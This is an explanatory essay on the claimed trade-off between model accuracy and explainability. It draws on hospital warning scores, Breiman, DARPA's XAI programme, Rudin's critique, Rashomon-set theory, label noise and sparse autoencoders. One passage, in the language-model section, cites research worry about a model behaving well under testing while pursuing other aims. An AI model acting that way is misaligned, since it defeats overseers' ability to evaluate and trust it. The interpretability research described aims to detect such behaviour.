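# Does making AI models explainable cost performance, and do sparse autoencoders remove the cost?

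## What the trade-off claim says and the terms needed to test it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from past cases to predict new ones. Many researchers believe there is a trade-off between performance and explainability, meaning that the better a model predicts, the harder it is for people to understand how it reaches its predictions. If they are right, a doctor, lender or judge who wants the reasons behind a prediction must accept worse predictions.

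Hospitals face a version of this choice when they pick a tool to spot patients whose condition is about to worsen. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a public scoring table from Britain's Royal College of Physicians. A nurse gives points for pulse, breathing rate and a few other vital signs, and can add them up on paper. eCARTv5 is a "gradient-boosted" model, which adds up the outputs of a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones, so no nurse could retrace its calculation. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, eCARTv5 scored 0.834 and NEWS scored 0.766 for telling deteriorating patients from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that chooses NEWS because staff can follow it therefore gives up some ability to identify these patients.

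Hospital wards also provide a counterexample to the theory that opaque models predict better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores over 362,926 patient encounters. eCART again predicted better than NEWS, but NEWS predicted better than the other two AI scores. One of those was the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial product whose maker has not published its structure, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was one hour for the Epic index, eight hours for NEWS and eleven hours for eCART.

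### How researchers train and score a model

A model learns from training data, and researchers judge it on test data, which are cases it has not seen, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of its training data and then do badly on new cases. Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, gives an example in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He had 30,000 chemical compounds of known structure and needed to predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. He used 25,000 compounds to train a decision tree, which sorts each case through a series of yes–no questions, and held back the other 5,000 for testing. The tree was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. Where data are scarce, researchers hold back a different portion in each of several rounds and average the results, which is called cross-validation.

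A model's input variables are the measurements that go into it, such as age or income, and each is one column of the data. Papers on this kind of data often call them "features". Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the same word for a pattern in a network's internal numbers that they take to stand for a concept.

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right, and it can mislead when one outcome is rare. Breiman also worked with records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. A rule that predicts survival for everybody is right about 79% of the time on those records but identifies none of the deaths. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The 0.834 for eCARTv5 is an AUC, so the model scores a random observation that preceded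 a deterioration higher than a random one that did not about 83 times in 100.

AUC measures only ranking, and a hospital still has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. A model with a respectable AUC can raise mostly false alarms. At its high-risk threshold, eCARTv5 flagged 38.6% of the observations that preceded a deterioration (its recall, or sensitivity), and 14.2% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.21 here.

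A good test score also doesn't show that a model is safe to use. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes a neural network from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. The network was accurate on test data, but its developers did not use it on patients because a model trained on those records might learn that a history of asthma lowers the risk and that asthmatics could stay at home. The test data could not expose this mistake because they came from the same hospitals and contained the same pattern.

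### Where the claim comes from

Breiman's 2001 essay is an early and much-discussed statement of the trade-off. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Most assumed a simple equation for how nature produces the data and estimated its terms. A small minority, including Breiman, treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for the procedure that predicted best.

Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests to show what the second culture had gained. A random forest grows perhaps 50 or 100 trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and combines their votes. The forest made fewer errors on all ten of his data sets, though by very different margins. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a large tree of court delays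 to Colorado judges, and they could read off which district was slow. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called this pattern the "Occam dilemma", after the principle that simpler explanations are better, because accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods".

He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result, rather than choosing between the two. On the hepatitis records, his forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted input variables and turns the sum into a probability. He then shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and measured how much the forest's errors increased. Two variables stood out, neither of which ranked near the top in the logistic regression. So although the essay states the trade-off bluntly, it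 also offers a way around it, which is to explain the complex model after training it.

Fifteen years later the claim became the premise of a research programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The agency's August call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), refers to "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and adds that the highest-performing methods are often the least explainable. The programme's manager, Gunning, presented the call to applicants a day after it came out. Gunning's slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), plot families of methods by prediction accuracy and explainability, with deep learning and decision trees at opposite extremes.

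The chart is not based on data. Its axes have no units, and the slides label it "notional". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) includes a version of it and also calls it notional. The chart sketched what the programme hoped to change, and the slides add a "new approach" that would make models more explainable while keeping performance high. By the time the programme ended in 2021, its managers believed they had seen cases in which training a system to explain itself also improved its predictions. Meanwhile, surveys of the field had begun using the chart outside its original context.

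Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticized the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objected that it compares methods without a stated way to measure explainability, and questioned whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She argues that for decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical treatment, developers should build models that people can understand in the first place. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful input variables.

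She says readability can even raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, switching algorithms on a fixed data set changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when her team could see what a model was doing, correct the data and train again. This evidence is her own account of her projects, and it comes from the kind of data where her argument is strongest. She acknowledges that some applications might need a black box, but says she has not found one among high-stakes decisions.

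The two sides are partly arguing about claims of different strength. Breiman wrote "generally" and DARPA wrote "often", which both allow exceptions, while Rudin denies that the conflict is necessary. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reads Breiman as claiming that algorithmic models must be complex to be accurate, which is somewhat stronger than his "generally". Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) state the trade-off more carefully in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*: for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. A single such task would make this claim true, so a hundred tasks on which readable models do well would not refute it, although they would make it much less important to anyone working on them. Crook and colleagues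 expect the trade-off to hold in areas such as images and language. The practical question is whether it also holds in credit scoring, sentencing and medicine.

### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read and follow, such as a short decision tree or a scoring table. Rudin adds that what counts as readable depends on the field, and that some models are more readable than others. For example, a person can easily follow a decision tree with five questions but not one with five thousand.

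A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives two reasons why this can happen: the calculation is too complicated, or its owner keeps it secret. The Epic index is a black box because it is secret, however complex it is. Publishing it might be enough to make it readable, without any research on explanation methods. A random forest is too complicated to follow even when it is fully public.

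A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's outputs using a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. Two examples are Breiman's shuffling of variables and training a small, readable model to imitate a large one.

Authors use "interpretable", "intelligible" and "explainable" inconsistently. Breiman treats simplicity and interpretability as the same thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes a trade-off between accuracy and "intelligibility". Rudin treats interpretable models and explained black boxes as opposites, and would prefer to call many explanations "summaries of predictions". DARPA called both "explainable", partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. Crook and colleagues use "explainability" throughout and take no position on whether it differs from interpretability. Two papers that disagree about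 "explainable AI" may therefore be discussing different kinds of model.

Neural networks are the standard case of a black box through complexity. A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and applies a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its output is

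a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where g is the fixed function. Training sets the weights w and the offset b, which then stay the same for every input. The outputs a change from one input to the next, and researchers call them activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every weight and every activation. Reading them is another matter, because there may be billions of them and a concept is usually spread over many units.

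Large language models are networks of this sort, but they need a different measure of performance. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving a probability to every possible token. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so a lower loss is better. The next-token loss is the average over a long text. Researchers can use it to measure how much altering a network's activations harms its performance.

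### Three costs under one name

The word "trade-off" covers three separate drawbacks: lower predictive performance, lower fidelity and greater use of computing power. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model computes. A method can avoid one of these drawbacks and still have another, as the hospital's options show.

Suppose the hospital adopts NEWS. The scoring table is its own explanation, so fidelity is complete, and it needs almost no computing. But the hospital gives up some predictive performance, because its AUC is 0.068 lower than eCARTv5's.

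Suppose instead that it keeps eCARTv5 and trains a short decision tree to imitate it, so that nurses can read an explanation for each prediction. The alarms are as good as before, but the explanations may lack fidelity to eCARTv5. If the tree agrees with eCARTv5 for 90% of patients, for one patient in ten the nurse reads reasons for a prediction that eCARTv5 did not make. Even where the two agree, as Rudin points out, the tree may have reached the prediction in a different way.

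A hospital could also look for a scoring table that predicts nearly as well as the complex model. The search can be large. Breiman calculated that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 input variables for a simple equation, and more than 75 million ways to choose five of 100. Searching that many options well takes computing power, but a nurse could still use the resulting table on paper. If the search finds nothing good enough, the hospital will have paid for the computing and must still accept either worse predictions or a model it cannot read.

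The comparison should also include people's time. Rudin's team in New York got its accurate, readable models by repeatedly cleaning and rebuilding the data. Crook and colleagues argue that any judgement about the trade-off must consider the available resources. Hatwell reviews their paper in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off* and summarises the result as a balance between performance, explainability and time.

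A sparse autoencoder is an additional network meant to break a trained network's activations into readable features. Its effect on performance depends on how engineers use it. If they only inspect the features, the original network's predictions don't change, but the autoencoder requires extra training and its features leave out some of the information in the activations. If they run the network on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations, the network can't use whatever the reconstruction missed, and its next-token loss is higher.

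## What surveys of explainable AI report about the trade-off

The DARPA chart sketched a trade-off without data. The main surveys of explainable AI from 2019 to 2026, which collect and organise research in the field, cite few measurements of the trade-off. Some describe it as a fact and others as a misconception, and both groups often support the claim by citing an essay or another survey.

### How a sketch became a reference

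Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classified about 400 contributions to the field. Their survey is separate from DARPA's documents, which share its main title. In the introduction, they accept that a model's performance trades off against its transparency, citing a 2018 survey by Došilović, Brčić and Hlupić.

They are more careful in a later passage on the trade-off, where they agree with Rudin that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the input variables are good. They expect a trade-off only when the pattern to be learned is complex, the data cover a wide range of possible values, and there are enough data to train a complex model. Some industrial data fail the second condition because physical limits keep the measurements closely correlated and within a narrow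 range, so a more complex model has nothing extra to learn. Researchers could test these conditions by experiment, but the passage cites only Rudin's essay, the DARPA programme, and a review of machine learning in industry.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues present what they call a "tentative" chart of interpretability against performance, inspired by the DARPA programme. The chart adds an area where they hope explanation methods will improve the balance. It shows a general trade-off, while the conditions and the agreement with Rudin appear only in the text.

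The same survey also uses "trade-off" in a second sense. Its passage on deep learning, citing an overview of the field by Gilpin and colleagues (2018), describes a trade-off between how simple an explanation of a system is and how completely it describes the system. A short explanation of a neural network has to leave things out, which makes the explanation less faithful but doesn't change the network's predictions. The two passages therefore describe different trade-offs and don't support each other.

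### The case that the trade-off is a misconception

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that science has not shown accuracy and interpretability to conflict in general, if we look at the whole process of working with data. They expect a readable model to end up more accurate because people can use it to correct the data and then retrain it, as in Rudin's account of her New York project.

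They make a separate claim about fixed data sets, where nobody corrects anything between runs, and for this one they cite measurements. For tabular data, they cite a 1993 study by Holte, which found that very simple models did surprisingly well, and a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues as evidence that logistic regression is often hard to beat. They also cite work on COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, yet it seems no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses a couple of variables.

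For images, Rudin and colleagues cite six papers on neural networks with a more interpretable design and say that these networks gain "substantial interpretability" without losing accuracy. However, they use a weaker standard of interpretability here than for a short decision tree, where a person can follow every step. An interpretable image network might show which part of a known picture a new picture resembles, while much of its calculation remains unreadable. They acknowledge this difference by separating fully from partially interpretable models. Even if the six papers are right, they don't show that a fully readable model can match a black box on images.

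The survey also makes concessions. Its authors say there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, meaning how few parts a model has, especially for extremely small models. Their general recipe for training an interpretable model even includes a setting for it. The computer looks for the model f that minimises

average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f).

For a decision tree, the loss can be the share of training cases it gets wrong, and the penalty can be its number of leaves. Leaves are the end points where the tree gives an answer. If C is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. A larger C gives a smaller tree. Whether the smaller tree is much less accurate depends on the data. If many trees have nearly the same error, the penalty selects a small one with little increase in error.

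Weak training methods also explain some of the apparent performance loss from using readable models. On Monk 2, a standard test problem, the older tree-building algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of test cases correctly, while a newer algorithm, GOSDT, reached 73.2% with nine leaves. CART adds one question at a time without revising earlier ones, whereas GOSDT searches for the best overall balance of accuracy and size. If we compared CART with a neural network, we would blame readability for errors that a better search can remove.

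Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote in their survey of explainable AI that understanding a system better can help people correct its deficiencies. So Rudin and colleagues put it too strongly when they wrote, two years later, that such surveys have "universally failed" to recognise that interpretability improves accuracy. But the two surveys do focus on different things. Much of the research on explainable AI approximates a black box with a simpler model, which generally loses accuracy. Rudin and colleagues point out that if the approximation lost none, the black box would be unnecessary. A readable model trained directly on the data doesn't approximate another model, so the same loss need not occur.

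### Crook and colleagues' revised claim

Crook and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by restating the claim. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. Most of it replies to Rudin's essay, on three points.

Rudin argued that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, incomplete and often useless. Crook and colleagues accept that her concerns may hold for methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, but they are more optimistic about methods that use its internal workings, some of which have passed tests of fidelity. They concede that heatmaps, which highlight the important parts of an image, can miss less important influences. But a partial explanation can still expose a fault, which might be harder to notice among the details of a complete one.

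They also doubt that researchers can always match a black box by constructing better input variables. They believe some data contain "hidden patterns", complicated combinations of inputs that help with prediction. Researchers spent decades designing variables for images and language by hand, but neural networks that learned their own did much better. People easily recognise faces and understand sentences, but can't describe how they do it in terms of pixels or word fragments.

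Finally, Crook and colleagues dispute Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict about as well as the best one. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably includes a model that people can read. Crook and colleagues answer that nobody has shown the set to be large in every field, or to contain a readable model. A decision tree also becomes unreadable if it grows large enough. Even if a good readable model exists, finding it could take an impractical amount of computing, because there is no known fast general method for finding an optimal decision tree.

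The reply about hidden patterns is convincing for images and language, but its examples provide little evidence about tables of medical or credit records. It is also a weaker objection to the 2021 survey than to the essay, because in the survey Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and text, and they propose more interpretable networks instead of decision trees. The remaining disagreement is about how readable such networks are and whether they lose accuracy.

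Crook and colleagues' revised claim is that, for some real-world tasks, performance and explainability necessarily trade off against each other *given the same amount of development time*. With more time, developers may find a model that is better on one measure and no worse on the other (a Pareto improvement). Crook and colleagues want both approaches to get the same amount of time, so a team that has a year to build a readable model should be compared with a team that has spent a year working out how a black box operates.

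They then describe the choice as a problem of keeping costs down over time. At every step, the system in use has a cost that falls as its performance and explainability rise:

cost = 1 / (w₁ × performance + w₂ × explainability),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how much each matters. Suppose a lender sets both weights to 1 and its current system scores 0.5 on both measures, so it costs 1 unit a month. The lender could switch today to a black box that scores 0.8 for performance and 0.3 for explainability, at 0.91 units a month. Or it could keep the current system for six months while it builds a readable model that scores 0.8 and 0.9, which will then cost 0.59 units a month. Over the first six months the black box is cheaper, at 5.5 units against 6. Over a year the readable model is cheaper, at 9.5 against 10.9. A lender that planned for a year and chose the black box would have a "regret"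 of about 1.4 units, which is the extra cost compared with the best option.

Both models in this example predict equally well, so the only disadvantage of the readable one is the wait. But no lender could make this calculation with real figures, because there is no accepted scale for explainability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues called for general measures of it in 2019, and Longo, Brcic and colleagues reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) that there were still no standard ones. For now, the formula helps people organise the decision. Crook and colleagues suggest that developers ask what expertise, tools, time and money they have, what their data are like, and how much performance and explainability matter to them. They think explainability may matter more in court and performance more in medicine.

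### Where the citations lead

Crook and colleagues name three works that assume the trade-off exists: the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, the 2018 survey by Došilović and colleagues, and a 2019 article on explainable AI by Gunning and others. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rely on the 2018 survey and on DARPA. A reader who follows these references through several publications finds no comparison of two models on the same data. Crook and colleagues do cite one such comparison, a 2022 study of public policy problems by Bell and colleagues, as evidence that the truth is more complicated.

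Longo and colleagues wrote a manifesto of 27 open problems in explainable AI, and the trade-off is not one of them. They mention it only in passing, in a section about interpretable models. They write that some scholars argue black boxes perform only marginally better than classical methods, citing Rudin, and they refer readers to Crook and colleagues for comparison. They do list as unsolved the narrower problem of turning a black box into a decision tree that is both small and accurate.

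Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) present both positions in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto. They include a chart whose title describes a trade-off between interpretability and learning performance, but give no source for it. A few pages later, they tell regulators that research shows the two are "not necessarily in conflict" when one considers the complete data science process. They give no reference for this claim either, though the wording is close to that of Rudin and colleagues, whom they cite elsewhere.

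Ramachandram and colleagues open their white paper with a choice between a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but gives no explanation and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain the diagnosis. The percentages are hypothetical. Rudin and colleagues had already objected to a similar example about a robotic surgeon because it leaves out the possibility of a machine that is both accurate and interpretable. The white paper is more useful on delay, which the other surveys discuss less. A detailed explanation of a stroke patient's scan takes time to compute, and a hospital may prefer a quicker, less complete one.

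These surveys also share authors. Speith wrote with both Crook and Longo, Del Ser and Herrera with both Barredo Arrieta and Longo, and Brčić with both Došilović and Longo. Five surveys that mention a trade-off therefore don't amount to five separate findings. A survey can establish what researchers believe and which studies exist, but measuring the loss in performance requires training a readable model and a black box on the same data, with similar effort, and scoring them on the same test cases.

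### How language models changed the question

A bank can compare a scoring table with a black-box model on the same loan records, but there is no equivalent test for a large language model because no fully readable model writes or answers questions nearly as well. Surveys that cover language models therefore focus instead on how much people can learn about a model that already exists.

Longo and colleagues say this is hard because language models have billions of parameters, and because many existing explanation methods were designed for classification and regression, not for generating text. A single unit may also respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call these units polysemantic and suspect that the network stores more features than it has units by overlapping them. The manifesto mentions sparse autoencoders as a successful way to separate the features, and calls mechanistic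 interpretability, the wider effort to reverse-engineer networks, promising for small models and toy problems. Longo and colleagues did not know whether the methods would work on models of a useful size.

Longo and colleagues also ask whether explanations will fall behind as models grow. A neural network's performance often follows a scaling law, y = a·xᵅ, where y is performance, x is something like the size of the network, and a and α are constants. Doubling x then multiplies y by 2ᵅ. The quality of the concepts inside a model might follow a similar law, or explanations might stop improving while abilities continue to grow. Early results from image models suggested that larger networks were no easier to interpret. Longo and colleagues take this as a reason to design models for interpretability from the start.

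Three years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported progress with larger models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. By mid-2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. They mainly ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Barez, Wu and colleagues worry about problems that behavioural tests can miss, such as a model that acts well during testing while pursuing other aims, and write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for these problems. The "trade-offs" in their abstract are the strengths and weaknesses of six research approaches, not a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

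Fidelity is the more pressing problem here, because inspecting a model leaves its predictions unchanged but can give people a wrong idea of how it works. Barez and colleagues list several known failures of sparse autoencoders. Some latents never activate, some duplicate each other, and the features can change when researchers repeat training from a different random starting point. They include false confidence based on a partial or mistaken understanding among the safety risks. They also warn against concluding too much from finding information inside a network, a caution that dates back to work with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations.

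Barez and colleagues treat "interpretability by design" separately from extracting features after training. It includes training networks with few active features or few connections, so that they are easier to interpret afterwards. These methods change the model itself, so they could reduce its predictive performance.

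## When restricting a model costs accuracy and when it does not

A lender that requires a readable model has fewer models to choose from. If it allows only decision trees with at most five questions, for example, it rules out random forests and neural networks. By the definition in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability trade off only when no accurate model is interpretable.

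Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) analyzed this idea formally in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They wrote that nobody had yet formally studied the statistical cost of interpretability, and that the lack of an agreed definition seemed to stand in the way. They therefore left the definition open, assumed that someone had already judged which models are interpretable, and asked what happens to accuracy when training has to pick one of those. Some conclusions follow simply because every model in the restricted class, S, is also in the full class, F.

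### Two parts of the accuracy difference

A model's error here is the share of new cases that it gets wrong. With unlimited data, training could find the best model in each class. With limited data, it usually finds a somewhat worse one, because it also fits the quirks of the training cases. The difference in error between the two trained models therefore has two parts:

error of trained S model − error of trained F model = approximation gap + (estimation gap of S − estimation gap of F).

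The approximation gap is the error of the best model in S minus the error of the best model in F. A class's estimation gap is the error of its trained model minus the error of its best model.

The approximation gap can never favour S, because the best model in S also belongs to F. The estimation gap is often smaller for S, because a smaller class contains fewer models that could fit the training data by luck. Suppose the best short tree for a hospital's patients has a 12% error rate and the best random forest has 10%. The hospital has only 500 records, and training on them produces a tree with a 14% error rate and a forest with 15%. The approximation gap is 2 points, and the estimation gaps are 2 points for the tree and 5 for the forest. The tree's error rate is one point lower than the forest's, since 2 + (2 − 5) = −1.

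This sum can produce almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that researchers who report a trade-off, such as Caruana, don't contradict those who report none, such as Rudin. Their analysis simplifies the problem by treating each model as interpretable to everyone or to no one, and by requiring that judgement to be independent of the training data. It also leaves out any gains from correcting the data and retraining.

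### A pattern that an additive score cannot learn

Suppose a patient recovers if she takes exactly one of two drugs. The infection continues if she takes neither, and the drugs are toxic if she takes both. A quarter of patients take neither drug, a quarter take both, a quarter take only the first, and a quarter take only the second.

Suppose a hospital's patients recover if they take exactly one of two drugs, but not if they take both or neither. The hospital wants a scoring table that gives w₁ points for the first drug and w₂ for the second, and predicts recovery when the total reaches a threshold t. To be right about patients on one drug, both w₁ and w₂ must be at least t. To be right about patients on neither, t must be above zero. Patients on both drugs then score at least 2t, which is above the threshold, so the table wrongly predicts that they will recover. The best a table can do is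 get three of the four groups right, for example with one point per drug and a threshold of one, which is 75% accuracy if the groups are the same size.

More data can't improve this, because the whole 25-point loss is an approximation gap. One extra term removes it. With x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 for patients who take each drug and 0 for the others, the score

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

is 1 for patients on exactly one drug and 0 for everyone else. The term x₁x₂ is an interaction, which lets the effect of one variable depend on another.

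A nurse could still read this formula. She could also read a decision tree that checks one drug and then the other, which also gets every case right. The gap comes from choosing an additive score for this pattern, and a different readable model avoids it. Models that combine variables become harder to follow as the number of variables grows. Thirty variables form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and nobody could follow a model that used most of these combinations. A neural network that must base its answers on a short list of named concepts can also have an approximation gap if the list leaves out something that matters.

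### Why a smaller class needs less data

A standard result in statistics shows how the size of a class affects the estimation gap. Take one model, chosen before anyone looks at the data. The chance that its error on n training cases differs from its true error by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). If training can choose among |F| models, the chance that at least one of them is misleading by this much is at most |F| times larger. Setting that chance to d and solving for t gives

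t = √((ln|F| + ln(2/d)) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − d, every model in the class then has a true error within t of its training error.

A scoring table might give each input variable a whole number of points from 0 to 9. A table with three given variables then has 1,000 possible versions, and a table with twelve has 10¹². With 1,000 training cases and d = 0.05, t is about 0.073 for the small class and 0.125 for the large one. The estimation gap can be up to twice t, because the chosen model's accuracy on the training cases may be t too high while the best model's is t too low. This limits the gap to 14.6 percentage points for three variables and 25 for twelve. The small class therefore has the better guarantee as long as its approximation gap is below about 10 percentage points.

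These are worst-case limits, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a trained model may do much better, so the hospital can't use them to predict which table will be more accurate. But they do show that a small class's advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows. With 100,000 training cases instead of 1,000, both limits are ten times smaller, and the advantage falls from about 10 points to about one.

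When the weights can be any number, the class contains infinitely many models, so statisticians use its VC dimension instead of counting them. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For the two drugs, an additive score can produce any pattern of answers for three of the four groups but not for all four, so its VC dimension is 3. Adding the interaction term raises it to 4. The term closes the approximation gap, but it also makes it easier for the model to fit accidental patterns. One such term does little harm, but thousands can do a lot of harm when data are scarce.

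### The Rashomon-set argument

Developers would like to know whether a good readable model exists before they spend months looking for one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that the larger class of models can provide a clue. The Rashomon set of that class contains every model whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the best model has a 20% error rate and the margin is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model with an error rate of at most 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

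The argument assumes that at least one simple model has a true error close to the best in the larger class. The developer can then search only the simple models and benefit from their smaller estimation gap. Suppose one of the 1,000 three-variable scoring tables is within one point of the best twelve-variable table. Searching those 1,000 tables is then guaranteed to come within 1 + 14.6 = 15.6 points of that best table, while searching all 10¹² versions is only guaranteed to come within 25 points.

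To estimate how likely such a simple model is, Semenova and colleagues first assume that the simple class is a random sample of the larger one. If the larger class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a simple class of 526 models is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. The simple class can therefore be smaller when the Rashomon ratio, the share of good models in the larger class, is higher.

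They acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random. Simple models may all lie in the wrong place, as the two drugs show, where every additive score gets at least one group wrong however many of them the hospital tries. For a more realistic version of the argument, they replace random sampling with two assumptions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that their predictions differ little.
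- A small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its measured loss.

If the Rashomon set is also large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models, each of these neighbourhoods must include a simple model. A larger set can contain more neighbourhoods, and so more simple models.

Developers can rarely check these assumptions directly, so Semenova and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in 38 tabular data sets. They trained five kinds of model on each, from logistic regression to random forests, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven questions deep. On the data sets with the largest ratios, all five kinds performed within about five percentage points of each other.

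However, a "large" ratio in this experiment was at most about 10⁻³⁹. At that rate, it would take more than 10³⁹ random picks to have a good chance of finding one good tree, so the sampling argument can't explain why simple methods did well. If the theory explains it, the explanation must depend on the assumption that simple models lie close to good complex ones. A margin of five points is also wide, since a hospital would not treat two models as equal if one made five more mistakes per hundred patients.

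The experiment suggests an easy test, which Rudin and colleagues recommend as a rule of thumb. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a data set, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. The test is imperfect because the methods also scored similarly on some data sets with small ratios. The methods may also have found nearly the same model, so the developer should check whether they disagree about individual cases. The test still partly answers Crook and colleagues' doubts about the size of the set, because developers can look for signs of a large set in their own data.

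### How noisy outcomes help simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that so many models do equally well on medical, court and credit records because the outcomes are noisy. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on things the records can't show, such as whether he will find a job. Clerical mistakes also add noise. The studies cited in the paper put the share of wrong labels in real data sets between 8.0% and 38.5%.

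In the two-drug example, noise in the outcomes narrows the gap between the two models. If chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes, a model's error changes from e to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. When 20% of outcomes are reversed, the additive score's error rises from 25% to 35% and the interaction model's from zero to 20%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. When 40% are reversed, the gap is only 5 points, so using the interaction gains much less accuracy even though the interaction is still there.

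Semenova and colleagues concentrate on the estimation gap and on how analysts respond to it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model was wrong 10% of the time and chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, it is now wrong 26% of the time, and the variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variable errors, performance on the training data is a less reliable guide to performance on new data.
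3. Analysts notice this during cross-validation and switch to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to four data sets and let cross-validation choose the depth of a decision tree, the chosen depth fell.
4. A larger share of the simpler class consists of good models. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. The researchers prove this for decision trees under certain conditions, one of which is that some of the input variables are of little use, and they observed the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 data sets.

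They also tested how noise affects a fixed class of models. When they reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, the number of good decision trees of depth four rose on average.

The argument is weakest where it links simple models to black boxes. In step 4, a "good" model is one that performs nearly as well as the best model in the simpler class, which may still be worse than the best random forest. The comparison with more complex models depends on step 3, and the argument no longer applies if cross-validation selects a large forest over the simpler class. Models in the simpler class may not be readable either, since a full decision tree with seven levels of questions has 128 leaves.

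Semenova and colleagues say that their evidence for the connection between noise and large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Yet they conclude that the use of black boxes in criminal justice, healthcare and lending rests on a "false premise" that they are likely to be more accurate. Their results support the weaker conclusion that noise makes a good simple model more likely. The developer still has to find out whether one exists for a particular set of records.

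### Images, text and other low-noise tasks

The case for simple models is much weaker for photographs and text. People nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, so there is little noise to shrink the approximation gap. A pixel means almost nothing without the pixels around it, just as each drug's effect depends on the other drug, but an image has thousands of inputs instead of two. This makes it hard to believe that every good image network has a short, readable rule close to it. Developers also often have millions of training examples, so the estimation gap that a restricted class could reduce is smaller. Semenova and colleagues warn that the trees they used to measure the Rashomon ratio may be unsuitable for images.

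Low noise can also be a problem in tabular data. In the experiment with reversed labels, cleaner data sets such as Car Evaluation and two of the Monk problems had fewer good decision trees than the noisier COMPAS and credit records.

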